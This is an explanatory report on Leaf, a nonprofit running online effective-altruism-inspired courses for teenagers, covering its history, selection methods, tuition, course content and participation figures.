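# Leaf's online fellowships and courses for teenagers on pressing world problems

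## What is Leaf, and why did its programmes move online?

Leaf is a nonprofit organisation that runs online courses for academically strong teenagers, roughly 15 to 19 years old. Students consider which of the world's problems matter most and how they could use their abilities to work on them. Leaf began in the United Kingdom in 2021 with a residential programme, where participants lived together for several days. It ran two more in 2022 and 2023 before moving its teaching online. Its main product is now a five-week course that takes about five hours a week, with versions based on mathematics, biology, history and artificial intelligence. In winter 2026, Leaf opened the courses fully to students outside the UK for the first time. Nearly all publicly available figures about Leaf come from people who have run it.

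Jamie Harris, a former teacher, took over Leaf in 2022 and made the case for its existence in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Harris (2024) argued that schools reward clever teenagers for getting into university and showing how clever they are, but give them little help in thinking about how to use their abilities for others. These teenagers are already choosing degree subjects and internships, and deciding which problems to read about. Harris thinks that without help, many will drift into careers because of family influence or prestige, or take up the problems the media covers most, while more neglected problems have too few talented people working on them.

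This argument is somewhat stronger in Britain because students specialise early. At about 16, at the end of Year 11, they sit GCSEs, which are exams in many subjects with 9 as the top grade. Most who plan to go to university then take only three or four A-level subjects in Years 12 and 13, and they usually apply for one particular degree. A student in Year 12, aged 16 or 17, has already dropped most subjects and has about a year left to pick a degree. Most of Leaf's participants have always been in Year 12. Harris first advertised for 16- to 18-year-olds, then lowered the minimum to 15 so that students still choosing their A-levels could come too.

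Even when a decision comes early, a short programme may not change it permanently. In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf*, Harris (2023) was unsure whether Leaf could attract truly exceptional people and whether it could keep them thinking about how to do good in the long term. Over the next few months, Leaf did much better at attracting them than at keeping them thinking about this.

Leaf's ideas come largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective altruists compare world problems to decide which deserve more effort, a process they call cause prioritisation. They commonly ask how large a problem is, how many people already work on it, and how much extra work would help. By this reasoning, a pandemic that may never happen can deserve more attention than a smaller problem that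 is in the news every week.

Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument starts from the premise that, if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. Someone can accept longtermism without accepting the stronger claim, found in the announcement for the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021), that anyone aiming to do the most good should focus on the very long run rather than on more immediate concerns.

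The advertising pages for Leaf's 2023 programmes invited "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic" students but did not name effective altruism. Leaf named the movement on its "About" page and in its answers to common questions (Harris, 2023, *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*).

### Who has run Leaf

Others had tried to take these ideas into schools before Leaf. Low's *High School EA Outreach* gathered reports from several earlier projects with pupils aged 13 to 18, and Harris was among the contributors. Alex Holness-Tofts, who set up Leaf's first programme, had co-written the curriculum of an introductory EA fellowship. Before joining Leaf, Harris taught full-time for three years, worked as a researcher at a longtermist think tank and founded a careers charity for people who want to help animals. According to his profile page, he now leads the courses team at the Centre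 for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, and is president of Leaf's board.

By the time Leaf sought funding for 2025, Jonah Boucher, a former maths and science teacher from the United States, had become Managing Director, according to his *Leaf Courses*. During 2025 Leaf gained legal status as a US charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In 2026 it brought Non-Trivial, a separate online research programme for teenagers, under the same legal entity, Leaf Inc. The two still run distinct programmes, but Leaf says they share leadership, with Boucher working full time across both and Harris, Joy Weirsum and Peter McIntyre as advisers.

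### Three residentials and the first online trials

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, funded the first residential. In their report on the fund's mid-2021 grants, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues listed two to Holness-Tofts: $37,800 for six months' salary to work on outreach to talented 16- to 18-year-olds, and $41,257 to expand and improve an October course on longtermism. Together, the grants come to nearly $5,000 for each of the 16 participants, though the salary also covered wider outreach to this age group. The fund's managers said they were excited about "careful experiments" with younger audiences and thought Holness-Tofts was an excellent person to run them.

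The team had no track record and only a basic website full of stock images when it wrote to about 200 schools. About 70 students applied and Leaf accepted 16. Harris had expected perhaps half of them to drop out, as often happens with free events, but he reports that all 16 came. An earlier account, *7 essays on Building a Better Future* (Harris, 2022), gives 15 participants. The programme, *Building a Better Future*, lasted eight days, and afterwards seven of the students entered an optional essay competition, on subjects from space tourism in 2100 to whether natural hazards could end humanity. Leaf marked the essays on a scale where a typical online post by a salaried researcher in the field would earn 3 out of 5. None quite reached 3, but all seven averaged at least 2 and won a prize. That is impressive for teenagers, though it is stronger evidence that Leaf had found able students than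 that the eight days had improved their work.

Harris repeated the format in August 2022, and 174 students applied. He had hoped for more, since emailing schools was supposed to scale. Of those who took part, 36% had the top grade in every GCSE, against a national figure that Harris gives as 0.6%. Their views on cause prioritisation seemed to shift, and a few stayed involved in unexpected ways just after the programme, but their longer-term engagement disappointed him. He also reported some anecdotal evidence for an existing worry about outreach at this age, that the material can overwhelm students. When a reader asked for more detail, he replied privately.

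Residentials are expensive, so in early 2023 Harris tried two online programmes to see whether they could provide a large fraction of the value at lower cost. One helped students choose a university degree, and the other focused directly on the world's most pressing problems. Together they drew 138 applicants, of about the same quality as the residential's. The degree programme appealed to fewer of them than he had expected, although it affected the choices of those who took it.

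Harris also wanted to use these courses to find and filter candidates for the residentials. Organisers could learn more about a student from a course than from an application form, because they could see who turned up and kept working. Leaf could then save its expensive residential places for students who had already shown that they would use them. In May 2023 he wrote that some of the most engaged or promising online participants would be at that summer's residential, and that he eventually wanted a pipeline of online programmes and competitions feeding into it.

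That summer's residential, the Changemakers Fellowship, was a week in an Oxford college with workshops, talks and time for students to work on their own projects. Students were then paired with a mentor. It had about 50 places, and Harris counted 755 applicants, more than four times the 2022 figure. He set out to recruit 8 to 20 counsellors, 6 to 12 facilitators, a safeguarding lead and an operations lead, or at least one staff member for roughly every three teenagers.

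The pipeline worked, but this weakened the case for the residential. Harris later concluded that some of the most promising people in Oxford were students whom the online programmes or Non-Trivial had already identified, and who had gained comparable value from those programmes. The value of a residential is what it adds beyond what its participants would have had anyway. If a student finishes an online course already keen to work on preventing pandemics, a week in Oxford may give her friends and a mentor, but Leaf had already found her. If the course did about as much for her as the week did, much of the residential's apparent success is due to the far cheaper course. This overlap matters most among the strongest students, because the hope of a few outstanding careers is usually what justifies spending so much per head.

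Some figures from the same year support this. Harris asked students with offers from Leaf's two later 2023 programmes whether they had already heard of effective altruism. Of the 63 who had, 14 had come across it first or mainly through Leaf and seven through Non-Trivial, together a third of the group. However, Harris wrote only that "some" of the most promising participants overlapped, and gave no count. The week in Oxford may also be why so many students applied to Leaf in the first place, since neither the early online trials nor the next one drew close to 755 applicants.

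The next programme was *History to Shape History*, a five-week online course in autumn 2023 and the first to start from a school subject. Harris had raised money to teach it in person over a weekend. He moved it online partly because earlier online trials had gone relatively well, and partly because feedback suggested that meeting in person would not raise demand enough to justify the cost. Only 153 students applied, and a paid advertising campaign, mostly on Instagram, went badly.

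The results for those who took part were more encouraging. They reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Oxford group had, and a larger rise in their interest in effective altruism and their support for improving the long-term future. The second comparison slightly overstates the online course's advantage, because about two-thirds of the Oxford students who answered Harris's question had already heard of effective altruism, against 41% of the history students, which left the Oxford group less room for an increase. Even so, a course that does roughly as well at a much lower cost is better value for money.

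### The three-month follow-up

Most evidence about programmes like these comes from asking participants whether the programme changed them. In *Development and evaluation of an extra-curricular programme*, a paper on a similar fellowship for medical professionals, 36 of 42 fellows reported a moderate or major effect on how they thought about their careers. Such answers are useful, but they cannot show what participants would have thought without the programme.

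Harris wanted a more rigorous evaluation for the Changemakers Fellowship. Three months after the week-long residential in Oxford, he and the Australian researcher Michael Noetel followed up applicants who had won a place and applicants who had narrowly missed one. Those who narrowly missed out should resemble the participants, so what they did afterwards gives a rough picture of what the participants would have done without the residential. Harris and Noetel then adjusted statistically for the remaining differences between the groups.

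Harris calls this an experiment, but as he describes it the selection process, and not a lottery, decided who went. The accepted students had, after all, impressed the selectors more, and a statistical adjustment can only deal with differences that somebody measured. Rejection may also have an effect of its own. Yale EA, a student group, suspected of its own fellowship that people it turned down became less likely to want to get involved. If that happened here, it would make the residential look better than it was. On the other side, some of the rejected applicants may have gone on to another programme such as Non-Trivial, which would shrink the gap between the groups. (For someone deciding what to fund, that is arguably the right comparison anyway.)

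The study was also small. If 50 students in each group had answered, a standard test comparing their averages would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.56 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect to expect from one week. Statistical adjustment would help somewhat, but a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. A survey at three months also can't show which careers these students will have.

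Harris reports some evidence of positive changes, but less than one might hope for given the resources spent. The study is unpublished and its effect sizes are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether it found a small but solid benefit or a noisy result. In November 2023 Harris offered to write a post on why he was turning away from residentials if readers would find it useful, but no such post appears in his list of posts up to May 2026.

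Harris guessed that overall the 2023 residential was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one, even though he now had more experience, a better-known programme and more time to spend on it. Part of the apparent fall may come from stricter measurement, since he had introduced the comparison with rejected applicants as a more rigorous test than he had used before. But his decision did not depend on the exact fraction. The residential had to be much better than an online course to be worth its price, and he had seen nothing to suggest that it was. After the survey results, he shelved residentials indefinitely.

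The follow-up study had not tested the online courses, and the case for them rested on participants' own reports and a low price. Harris felt pessimistic enough about Leaf's prospects that autumn to apply for several other jobs. In December 2023 he tried another way to support the most promising students, placing six of them, mainly from the Oxford group, in online work experience with five organisations. By the following May he counted one clear success. Another placement had probably been slightly net negative for its host, one had stopped early, one had never begun, and the last organisation was only just starting with its two interns. By then the online courses of early 2024 had drawn about ten times as many applicants as the history pilot, and he had decided to build Leaf around them.

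## Who gets in, and how does a five-week course run?

Since early 2024, Leaf's online courses have kept the same basic format of reading, exercises and a discussion call each week. The entry rules have changed much more, and so have the names Leaf gives to the students it accepts.

### Who can apply

Leaf advertised its summer 2026 courses to students aged 15 to 19, a slightly wider range than in early 2024, when the courses were for school Years 11 to 13 (roughly ages 15 to 18).

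Since winter 2026, applicants have been able to live anywhere. They need fluent English and must be able to join live sessions during the afternoon or evening in the UK or US, according to *Leaf Summer 2026*, a listing on an effective altruism website. A 4 p.m. call in London in January starts at midnight in Singapore. In the first international cohort, 84% of students offered a place took it up, down from 92% in the previous cohort. Leaf blames the drop on time zones, which also hurt attendance at some courses' calls. Price may also have contributed, because Leaf introduced tuition for the same cohort, although families could ask for a free place.

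It is less clear whether students in Ireland could join earlier. In May 2024 Harris planned to admit them that summer, partly to avoid tailoring the courses too closely to the UK. But when Boucher later sought funding for 2025, he wrote that Leaf had focused on the UK so far and listed Europe among the places it might reach. According to Leaf's account of winter 2026, only UK-based students could join the earlier cohorts, for logistical and legal reasons. The Irish plan probably fell through, or brought in so few students that Boucher and Leaf didn't mention them.

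### The application and the puzzle test

Applicants first fill in a form, which takes about 30 minutes. The form has questions about making a difference in the world and offers newsletters from other organisations, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Applicants then take a puzzle and personality assessment. *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* listed a priority deadline of 15 December for the course starting on 19 January 2026. Summer applicants had until 1 May for a July start.

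Leaf says it selects for talent, agency, altruism and honesty, but its public summary doesn't give the weight of each. Talent is probably the easiest to test. Applicants can guess what a good answer about altruism looks like, and they can do the same on personality questionnaires.

In its earlier programmes, Leaf relied more on school grades. For the 2023 residential, it asked for a high proportion of GCSEs at grades 8 and 9, according to Next Steps South West's listing, *Leaf Changemakers Fellowship*. In early 2024, most successful applicants would have, or expect, a high proportion of 9s, according to STEM Learning's *The mathematics of morality* (2024). GCSE grades reflect years of work, but they also depend on the school and are little help in comparing students in different countries.

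By summer 2024 Leaf was also using a puzzle test that Spencer Greenberg and the company SparkWave had developed to measure general mental ability. The test compares applicants with adults rather than other teenagers, so a student at the 91st percentile did better than 91% of the adults whose scores set the scale.

The students whom Leaf accepted in winter 2026 averaged the 91st percentile, and a growing share were above the 99th. The median Fellow in summer 2024 had scored at the 95th. These figures are not really comparable, so the difference may not mean that standards fell. The 2024 Fellows were about the top 7% of applicants, while Leaf accepted 11% in winter 2026. A few low scores can also pull an average below the median. If nine students score at the 97th percentile and one at the 37th, their average is 91 but their median is 97.

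Both figures probably overstate the students' ability somewhat. Leaf uses the test to choose students, so some of them will have had a good day and would do a little worse on a second attempt.

Non-Trivial's scores are harder to explain. According to Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, the median student accepted onto Non-Trivial's introductory research programme in 2026 scored just below the 99.9th percentile on a SparkWave puzzle test. So about 266 of its 3,823 applicants did roughly as well as the best adult in a thousand. This is possible for a programme that attracts olympiad medallists, but the same result could appear if the adults who set the scale were a weak comparison group, or if some applicants had help from a friend or an AI model. Non-Trivial excluded applicants for verified dishonesty for the first time that year, and the median was still higher than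 in any earlier cohort. Similar doubts apply to Leaf's scores, which are much less extreme.

About half of the 2024 Fellows were female, and about two-thirds chose an ethnicity other than white. Most successful applicants do not already know effective altruism well. Half of those accepted in winter 2026 reported no contact with the movement, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or the blog *Astral Codex Ten* in the previous three months. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such sources.

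### Fellows, Finalists and Independent Learners

In 2026, students who win a taught place are called Finalists. In 2024, Finalists were a middle tier, below Fellows, who received the most discussion, mentoring and recognition, and above Independent Learners, who worked through the online material by themselves. Around 250 Fellows, 250 Finalists and 1,200 Independent Learners completed a course in 2024.

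In summer 2025 Leaf began using "Fellow" for a much smaller group, about 1% of applicants, whom it chose for project work after the course. Non-Trivial also calls the students on its summer research programme Fellows. The closest match to a 2024 Leaf Fellow is a 2026 Finalist, but the comparison is rough because Leaf now gives taught places to a larger share of applicants.

The lowest tier, Independent Learner, has changed least. Everyone who applies can still use the self-paced courses for free, even if they are rejected. Each extra learner costs Leaf almost nothing, and a 16-year-old who narrowly misses a place can still start on the same subject, though without the calls.

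### What families pay

The early 2024 courses were free, and some parents made donations. For winter 2026 Leaf replaced the donations with four tuition tiers, called Free, Subsidised, Standard and Supporter. Leaf told families in its call for applications that most pay about $200. But 42% used the Free tier, and some of the others presumably paid the Subsidised rate, so Leaf may have overstated how many pay that much.

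Leaf later described the tuition as voluntary and said it gave free access to every family that asked. This makes the tiers closer to a suggested donation than a normal fee. But a family that sees a $200 price and stops reading may never apply.

### The five weeks

Each student joins one of four courses. The winter 2026 courses spanned six weeks, from 19 January to 1 March, and the summer courses ran from 12 July to 16 August. Leaf scheduled another cohort for 12 October to 22 November.

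Much of the week's work is material that students read and answer in their own time. One of Leaf's free courses, on choosing a degree, is a good example. It has an introduction and five weekly blocks of 15 to 26 short lessons each. Some lessons are quizzes, and others are activities in which students apply an idea to their own plans. The course has 103 lessons but only two hours of video, so most of it is reading. Each of the first four blocks ends with suggestions for further exploration, and the last block includes advice on making the most of the week's discussion call.

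Students with a taught place also hand in five activities over the course and get feedback on them. Depending on the course, the work may include problem sheets or a project. In early 2024 Harris added a weekly essay competition to the history course.

Students earn a certificate by handing in the activities. Leaf counts those who hand in one to three of the five as having dropped out partway, but does not say in its public summary whether four are enough for a certificate. It credits each student who earned a certificate in winter 2026 with at least 25 hours of work. Five weeks at five hours a week is exactly 25, so this is probably the planned workload rather than a measurement. A "completion" could mean much less in 2024, when Boucher counted over 1,600 across all three tiers and described them as five or more hours of content.

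Courses also include talks, workshops and question sessions with outside speakers. On the mathematics course in early 2024, the speakers were professionals who use maths to work on pressing problems. Students could also get help with Oxford and Cambridge interviews and with UCAS, the British system for university applications. Harris has complained that schools focus on university entry, but his listing for the course said it would "boost your UCAS/CV". This was probably sensible advertising, since a 17-year-old with exams coming needs a reason to give up 25 hours. It also means some applicants may care more about the certificate than about the world's problems, and Leaf has to use the questions about altruism to identify them.

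Between calls, students in 2024 could talk to each other on Discord, an online chat service. They kept access to Discord and the course material after the five weeks ended.

### The discussion calls

In 2024 a facilitator held a weekly call with about five Fellows for five weeks. Leaf compared these calls to tutorials at Oxford and Cambridge, where one or two students discuss their work with an academic. Many of Leaf's facilitators were university students or had recently taken a Leaf course, and none were academics. Harris thought the former participants were great at facilitating, and estimated that with their help he could make each course 50% larger without hiring anyone from outside.

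Leaf still finds its facilitators in roughly this way. In its summer 2026 flyer, Leaf promised mentors studying at Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League. To cover American hours, it had looked for students at top US universities to do a few hours of paid work a week. Some facilitators stay for years. Sam had been one for a long time before becoming Head of Courses for the winter 2026 cohort.

Tutorials in groups of five need a lot of facilitators, so for 2025 Boucher planned to replace them with seminars of 10 to 30 students. He expected this to halve the cost per Fellow, and he said recent experiments suggested no significant harm to students' experience or outcomes. Leaf also hoped to save money by paying less for facilitation.

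Leaf has not published the size of its 2026 groups. It advertised "small-group seminars" in its call for applications, which could mean six students or fifteen. Groups of five seem unlikely, because the 368 students who enrolled in winter 2026 would have needed about 74 calls a week, and Leaf and Non-Trivial together employed only 42 young adults that year, some of whom had other jobs. Groups of 15 would have needed about 25 calls a week.

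Students get less time to talk when the group is larger. If a facilitator takes ten minutes of an hour-long call, five students can each speak for ten minutes, but twenty can each speak for only two and a half. A shy student in a larger group can stay silent for the whole course. The facilitator also learns less about each student, which matters to Leaf because it uses the courses to spot people for further opportunities.

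Larger groups have some advantages besides price. When two students miss a call, it matters less in a group of fifteen than in a group of five, which is left with three. Leaf also needs fewer facilitators, so it can keep the best ones.

The evidence so far suggests that students don't mind the change much. In summer 2025 Leaf taught about twice as many students as the year before, at half the net cost to its funders, and reported comparable feedback and outcomes. Fellows in early 2024 rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.6 in winter 2026 and 8.7 in summer 2026. The drop is small and may have nothing to do with the calls, because the 2024 Fellows were a more select group. But ratings are a weak test of group size, since few of the later students had tried a call with four others and could compare the two.

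### After the course

In early 2024, students who finished could apply for a mentor and up to £1,000 for a project. Leaf also offered weekly calls to help them make a long-term career plan, and online work experience, which it had tried with six students. According to the listings, students had to apply for or earn these extras.

Some projects came directly out of the courses, such as research on a topic that interested a student. One group of former students was making a podcast about effective altruism and its limitations. Others were organising a non-uniform day at several schools to raise money for charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. About a third of the history Fellows proposed their own project in early 2024.

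Of the AI Fellows, 68% also signed up for a further programme, as did 32% of those on the mathematics and history courses. STEM Learning's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI* mentions one option, a Leaf group taking an AI safety course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Signing up is quick, so these figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of further study.

In summer 2025 Leaf gave its most promising students more structured help. After the main course, the new Fellows worked on project ideas and began longer-term relationships with mentors. They produced 35 project proposals, at a cost of about $142 per Fellow. If each Fellow wrote one proposal, the scheme cost about $5,000, less than a fifth of what Leaf had spent on its early 2024 courses. Leaf's announcement did not include the more important figure, the number of proposals that became finished projects.

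By 2026 the most obvious next step for a strong student was Non-Trivial, which is free. It starts with a spring programme that introduces research through independent work and learning with other students. Students selected for the summer stage spend about eight weeks on their own project with a mentor and can apply for grants of $1,000. The few who go further can win scholarships, three of them worth $10,000 each.

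Leaf referred 43 of its winter 2026 graduates to Non-Trivial's spring programme, about one for every seven students who earned a certificate. Twenty of the 43 had not applied to Non-Trivial themselves. Leaf calls these students "counterfactual finds", meaning that Non-Trivial would not have found them otherwise, though some might have applied in a later year.

Non-Trivial had already rejected the other 23, and accepted them after they did well at Leaf. This supports Harris's old idea that organisers can learn more about a student from a course than from an application form. A student may do badly on a puzzle test and then hand in five thoughtful pieces of work. But the two programmes share leadership, and Non-Trivial may have been more generous to students its colleagues recommended. Comparing how these 23 did on the research programme with how everyone else did would help test this, but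 Leaf has published only the combined result, that 417 of the 532 students accepted completed the programme.

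## What do the courses teach?

Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* describes its four courses, three of which start from a school subject. Students on *The Mathematics of Morality* consider how they can do the most good with mathematics and quantitative careers. Students on *Biology for a Better Tomorrow* consider the same question for biology, from medicine to research. Those on *History to Shape History* look for lessons that could help steer humanity onto a better path. The fourth, *Dilemmas and Dangers in AI*, is about steering AI to benefit humanity.

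By summer 2026 Leaf was advertising *Policy, Power, and Progress* in place of the history course. The new course draws on philosophy, economics and law as well as history, so it should appeal to students who would not have signed up for the old one.

Leaf calls the first three courses subject-specific. The AI course is cause-specific, because it starts from one of the world's problems. Subject-specific courses leave more room for cause prioritisation, because their students have not yet committed to a problem. A student on the mathematics course might end up interested in modelling epidemics or in measuring which charities work, whereas a student who joins the AI course has already accepted, at least for five weeks, that AI deserves her attention.

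In early 2024 Harris ran both kinds at once to compare their applicants and effects. He put far less effort into the AI curriculum than into the others, but Fellows were very likely to recommend all three courses. He took this as a sign that Leaf could add new courses quickly. But the Fellows may have been mostly rating the discussions and each other's company, in which case the ratings are poor evidence of how good the reading was.

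Boucher wanted to test the feasibility of one to three more courses in 2025. Leaf had already piloted one on biological risks, and he listed economics, animal advocacy and s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) as possibilities. None of these was a separate course in summer 2026, although economics is now part of the policy course.

The weekly readings for the four main courses do not appear to be public, but the syllabuses are public for the free course on choosing a degree and the pilot on biological risks. These syllabuses are a decent guide to how Leaf teaches, though the main courses may differ.

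### Choosing a degree by choosing whom to help

The first week of Leaf's degree course contains very little about degrees, and only one of its 26 lesson titles includes the word. Students start by asking themselves "why" several times, then look at what makes a career fulfilling, whether to follow a passion and how much they might earn. The fifteenth lesson is "How to achieve 100s of times more by considering who to help", and the next ten develop this idea, covering the cost of saving a life, then future generations, then nonhuman animals.

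One of the ten is called "A simple trick to save 10x more lives". Effective altruists usually make this kind of argument by comparing charities. If one charity saves a life for £50,000 and another does it for £5,000, someone with £50,000 can save one person through the first or ten through the second. Most people accept this once they see the numbers. It is a bigger step to say that a student could do even more good by helping animals or people not yet born. She would need to judge how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, or how reliably anyone today can help people in 200 years.

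The second week includes a lesson for would-be doctors called "Can't you save more lives with a medical degree?" Effective altruists often argue that one more doctor in a rich country makes less difference than it seems, because someone else would have taken the place at medical school and treated most of the same patients. Students then learn a framework for prioritising pressing problems, take a quiz on it and apply it. The framework is presumably the usual one of scale, neglect and tractability.

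They return to their list of degrees only after this, to consider which are relevant. One lesson is called "Downrating, not deleting, degree options", so students seem to move a degree that does badly at this stage down the list rather than remove it.

Leaf builds cause prioritisation into a course about university through the order of the topics. Students first think about whom to help and which problems are most pressing, and then about which degrees would be useful. A school careers adviser would probably start with what a student enjoys and is good at, then look at where it leads. On Leaf's course, a student choosing between medicine and mathematics might decide in the second week that preventing pandemics matters most. Mathematics may then look like a better choice, because people who model epidemics need it.

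The third week covers career capital, meaning the skills, qualifications and connections that make someone more useful later. Students compare specialist and transferable career capital, and consider what they can leave until later in life to learn. Some of the advice is quite directive, such as a lesson called "Start STEM-y and broaden later" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The reasoning is probably that a mathematics graduate can move into economics more easily than an economics graduate can move into mathematics. This is sensible for a student who is equally good at both, but less helpful for gifted historians, for whom Leaf has run a course.

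The last two weeks are closer to ordinary university advice. Students widen their list of options, look for niche ones, run quick experiments "to avoid degrees you'll regret", and score the remaining options, including backups. Then they make a plan with milestones, decide who will hold them to it, and start on a personal statement. A lesson called "Why did the patient die?" probably introduces the pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. Students could find this advice useful even if they disagreed with everything in the first week about future generations.

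### The pandemic course

Leaf ran its pilot on biological risks around autumn 2024, with Beth Burke in charge of the content. The five weekly themes were the many disciplines involved in preventing pandemics, the potential for a pandemic, international cooperation, the changing idea of biorisk, and the future of the field, including how students could get involved. Leaf told students in *Preventing Pandemics and Battling Biorisks* that they were mostly free to explore whatever interested them once they had done the core work. The main page each week had five required resources and ten optional ones, and each additional page had five of each.

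In week 2, students had a main page and two additional pages, which makes 15 required items. At five to ten minutes each, these take 75 to 150 minutes. Students also had to read three introductory texts and write a short essay with proper references. If the pilot included a discussion call, as Leaf's other courses do, a slow reader could easily have used up the usual five hours. Few students probably got through many of the 20 optional items, since some last over an hour.

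The main page that week, *An Introduction to Early Warning Systems and Biosurveillance*, is about spotting outbreaks early. One of its examples is the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that sequences the genetic material in wastewater. The project's researchers look for anything unusual, such as unknown viral fragments that keep becoming more common in several countries, whereas an ordinary test looks for a particular known virus. They could therefore notice a new disease before anyone had identified it. Students also read about a sensor built by Khalid Salaita's team at Emory University. It has a tiny DNA-based motor that stalls when it meets a virus particle.

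The two additional pages cover how a pandemic could start. *When A Pangolin Becomes Patient Zero* (2024) is about diseases that jump from animals to people. Stressed animals shed more virus, so crowding live animals into a market or destroying their habitat can make a jump more likely. In Australia, for example, hungry fruit bats passed Hendra virus to horses, which passed it to people. Students also read that scientists had not settled whether pangolins played any part in the origin of COVID-19. The required resources are fairly mainstream and include a *BMJ* article on conservation and pandemic prevention and a short article on viruses in fur-farmed animals. The other page covers laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse.

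Students then chose whether the next "Disease X", a name for an unknown disease that could cause a serious epidemic, would come from nature, from an accident or from deliberate or military misuse, and wrote 300 to 500 words to persuade a reader of it. In week 4 they wrote a piece of the same length to inform the reader about a single pathogen. The instructions in *An Introduction to 21st Century Biorisk* were to explain why it could have pandemic potential, without arguing that it would cause the next pandemic. This distinction is useful to practise because people who write about catastrophic risks often start by saying that something could happen and end up saying that it will.

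For the last assignment in *An Introduction to 21st Century Science*, each student proposed a project on a biological risk of their choice, in writing or as a short video. The project could be about a weakness in healthcare or a flaw in the law. Students had to explain why the problem mattered, what they would do and what result they wanted. Anyone who built a prototype by the end of the year could send it in for feedback, and Burke offered private sessions to help develop the idea.

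### How AI and animals come in

The early 2024 listing for the AI course advertised speakers who work on existential risks from AI, meaning risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. According to STEM Learning, former students were also doing research projects on "various risks from AI", so the course was probably not only about extinction. The BlueDot Impact course open to them afterwards was *AI Safety Fundamentals*.

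The listing has nothing specific about more immediate harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, though students may well have discussed them. AI has changed so much since then that the 2026 course is probably quite different.

Animal welfare is less prominent in the public material. It appears most clearly in the first week of Leaf's degree course, which has one lesson called "Neglected nonhumans" and two called "Why worry about nonhumans?", the second of which is an activity. The pandemic course also mentions animals, but it covers wet markets and fur farms as possible sources of human infection. In summer 2026 Leaf described the biology course as science in the service of "human flourishing and the natural world", which could include animal welfare or mean only conservation. The course on animal advocacy was only ever one of Boucher's possibilities for 2025.

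### Do students learn to disagree?

Leaf would like its students to become more interested in effective altruism. Harris treated the history students' growing interest in it as a good result. *Leaf Summer 2026*, a listing on an effective altruism website, is labelled "Building effective altruism", though whoever runs the website may have chosen the label. This doesn't make the teaching one-sided, since most teachers hope their students will come to like the subject. But effective altruism includes contested moral claims, so it matters whether students hear the objections.

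The material on longtermism is the most one-sided. In week 4 of the pandemic course, students had to read *Longtermism and Public Health*, which presents the view through the philosopher William MacAskill. Students also read that he is "the founder" of effective altruism, though he is one of several founders. Two of the five required resources are about MacAskill and his views, and the other three are videos about engineered pathogens and biological weapons. Judging by their titles, none is a critique of longtermism.

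The text goes straight from the likely number of future people to the conclusion that their interests must be a key moral priority, which leaves out much of the argument. Someone might agree that future people matter as much as anyone else but doubt that we can predict how our actions will affect them. Students also read that when someone who would have had children dies, longtermists count the loss of a potentially endless line of descendants. Many philosophers would reject this because they think we should make future people's lives go well but have no duty to make sure that more people exist. A 16-year-old new to the argument is unlikely to think of both objections alone.

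The same text is more careful about the danger itself. Students learn that, according to the biosecurity expert Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, few people have the knowledge to make an effective biological weapon, and that the cult Aum Shinrikyo failed when it tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax. They also read that a large secret plot by a government is extremely unlikely. But they are then told that "the mere possibility underscores the significance of biorisk". This is a weak argument, because almost anything is possible, and a one-in-a-thousand risk deserves far more effort than a one-in-a-billion risk. A student who had learned the usual questions about scale and tractability ought to object to it.

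The written assignments give students practice in arguing from evidence. In week 2 they could take any of three sides, all based on the assumption that the next pandemic is worth worrying about, and in week 5 they could pick any problem as long as it was a biological risk. No assignment required students to argue that malaria, say, deserves funding more. That is reasonable for a course on pandemics, but it means students on a cause-specific course can disagree about a lot without ever questioning the choice of cause.

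In the degree course, the titles "Forgotten future generations" and "Neglected nonhumans" already imply that these groups get too little attention. No title refers to special duties to family or community, or to the worry that ranking problems favours whatever is easiest to count. Students do get lessons called "Taking advice too far", "Should you actually do that?" and "Agency, and taking advice seriously but not literally". In another lesson, they "build up" their ideas and then knock them down. They also do activities on future generations and nonhumans, where they may be free to disagree. Most of this seems to teach students to doubt their own plans, which is valuable, rather than the moral ideas behind the course.

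Leaf's public material leans towards effective altruist conclusions, while giving students some of the tools to dispute them. The discussion calls could offset much of that lean. One former student, quoted in Leaf's flyer, liked the "open exploration" and the encouragement to reflect, but Leaf chose which quotes to print. The former students' podcast is better evidence of openness, because Leaf was supporting them even though they planned to cover the movement's limitations. How often objections come up in an ordinary call probably depends on the facilitator.

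## How many take part, what does it cost, and does it change what they do?

In early 2024, 1,563 students applied for Leaf's three online courses, about twice as many as for the 2023 residential in Oxford. Harris credited a better product, a better website and a former student's TikTok video, which got 100,000 views. More than 3,500 students applied that summer. The table covers the main cohorts, and all its figures come from people who run Leaf. A blank cell means that Leaf's announcements give no figure.

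| Cohort | Applicants | Taught students | Certificates | Independent Learners who finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1,563 | | | | |
| Summer 2024 | over 3,500 | | | | |
| Summer 2025 | | 367 | | | 68% |
| Winter 2026 | 3,901 | 368 | 320 | 657 | 87% |
| Summer 2026 | 3,580 | | 364 | 470 | 76% |
| Autumn 2026 | | | | | |

The autumn 2026 courses ended on 22 November, and Leaf does not appear to have published any results from them yet.

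Applications have barely grown since summer 2024. Boucher hoped to double them in 2025, but the total was only slightly higher in winter 2026, when Leaf opened the courses worldwide and received 3,901 applications from more than 90 countries. Unless nearly all of those applicants were British, fewer people applied from Britain than in summer 2024. After the early 2024 courses, Harris had warned that it might be hard to advertise a new cohort to the same audience every term.

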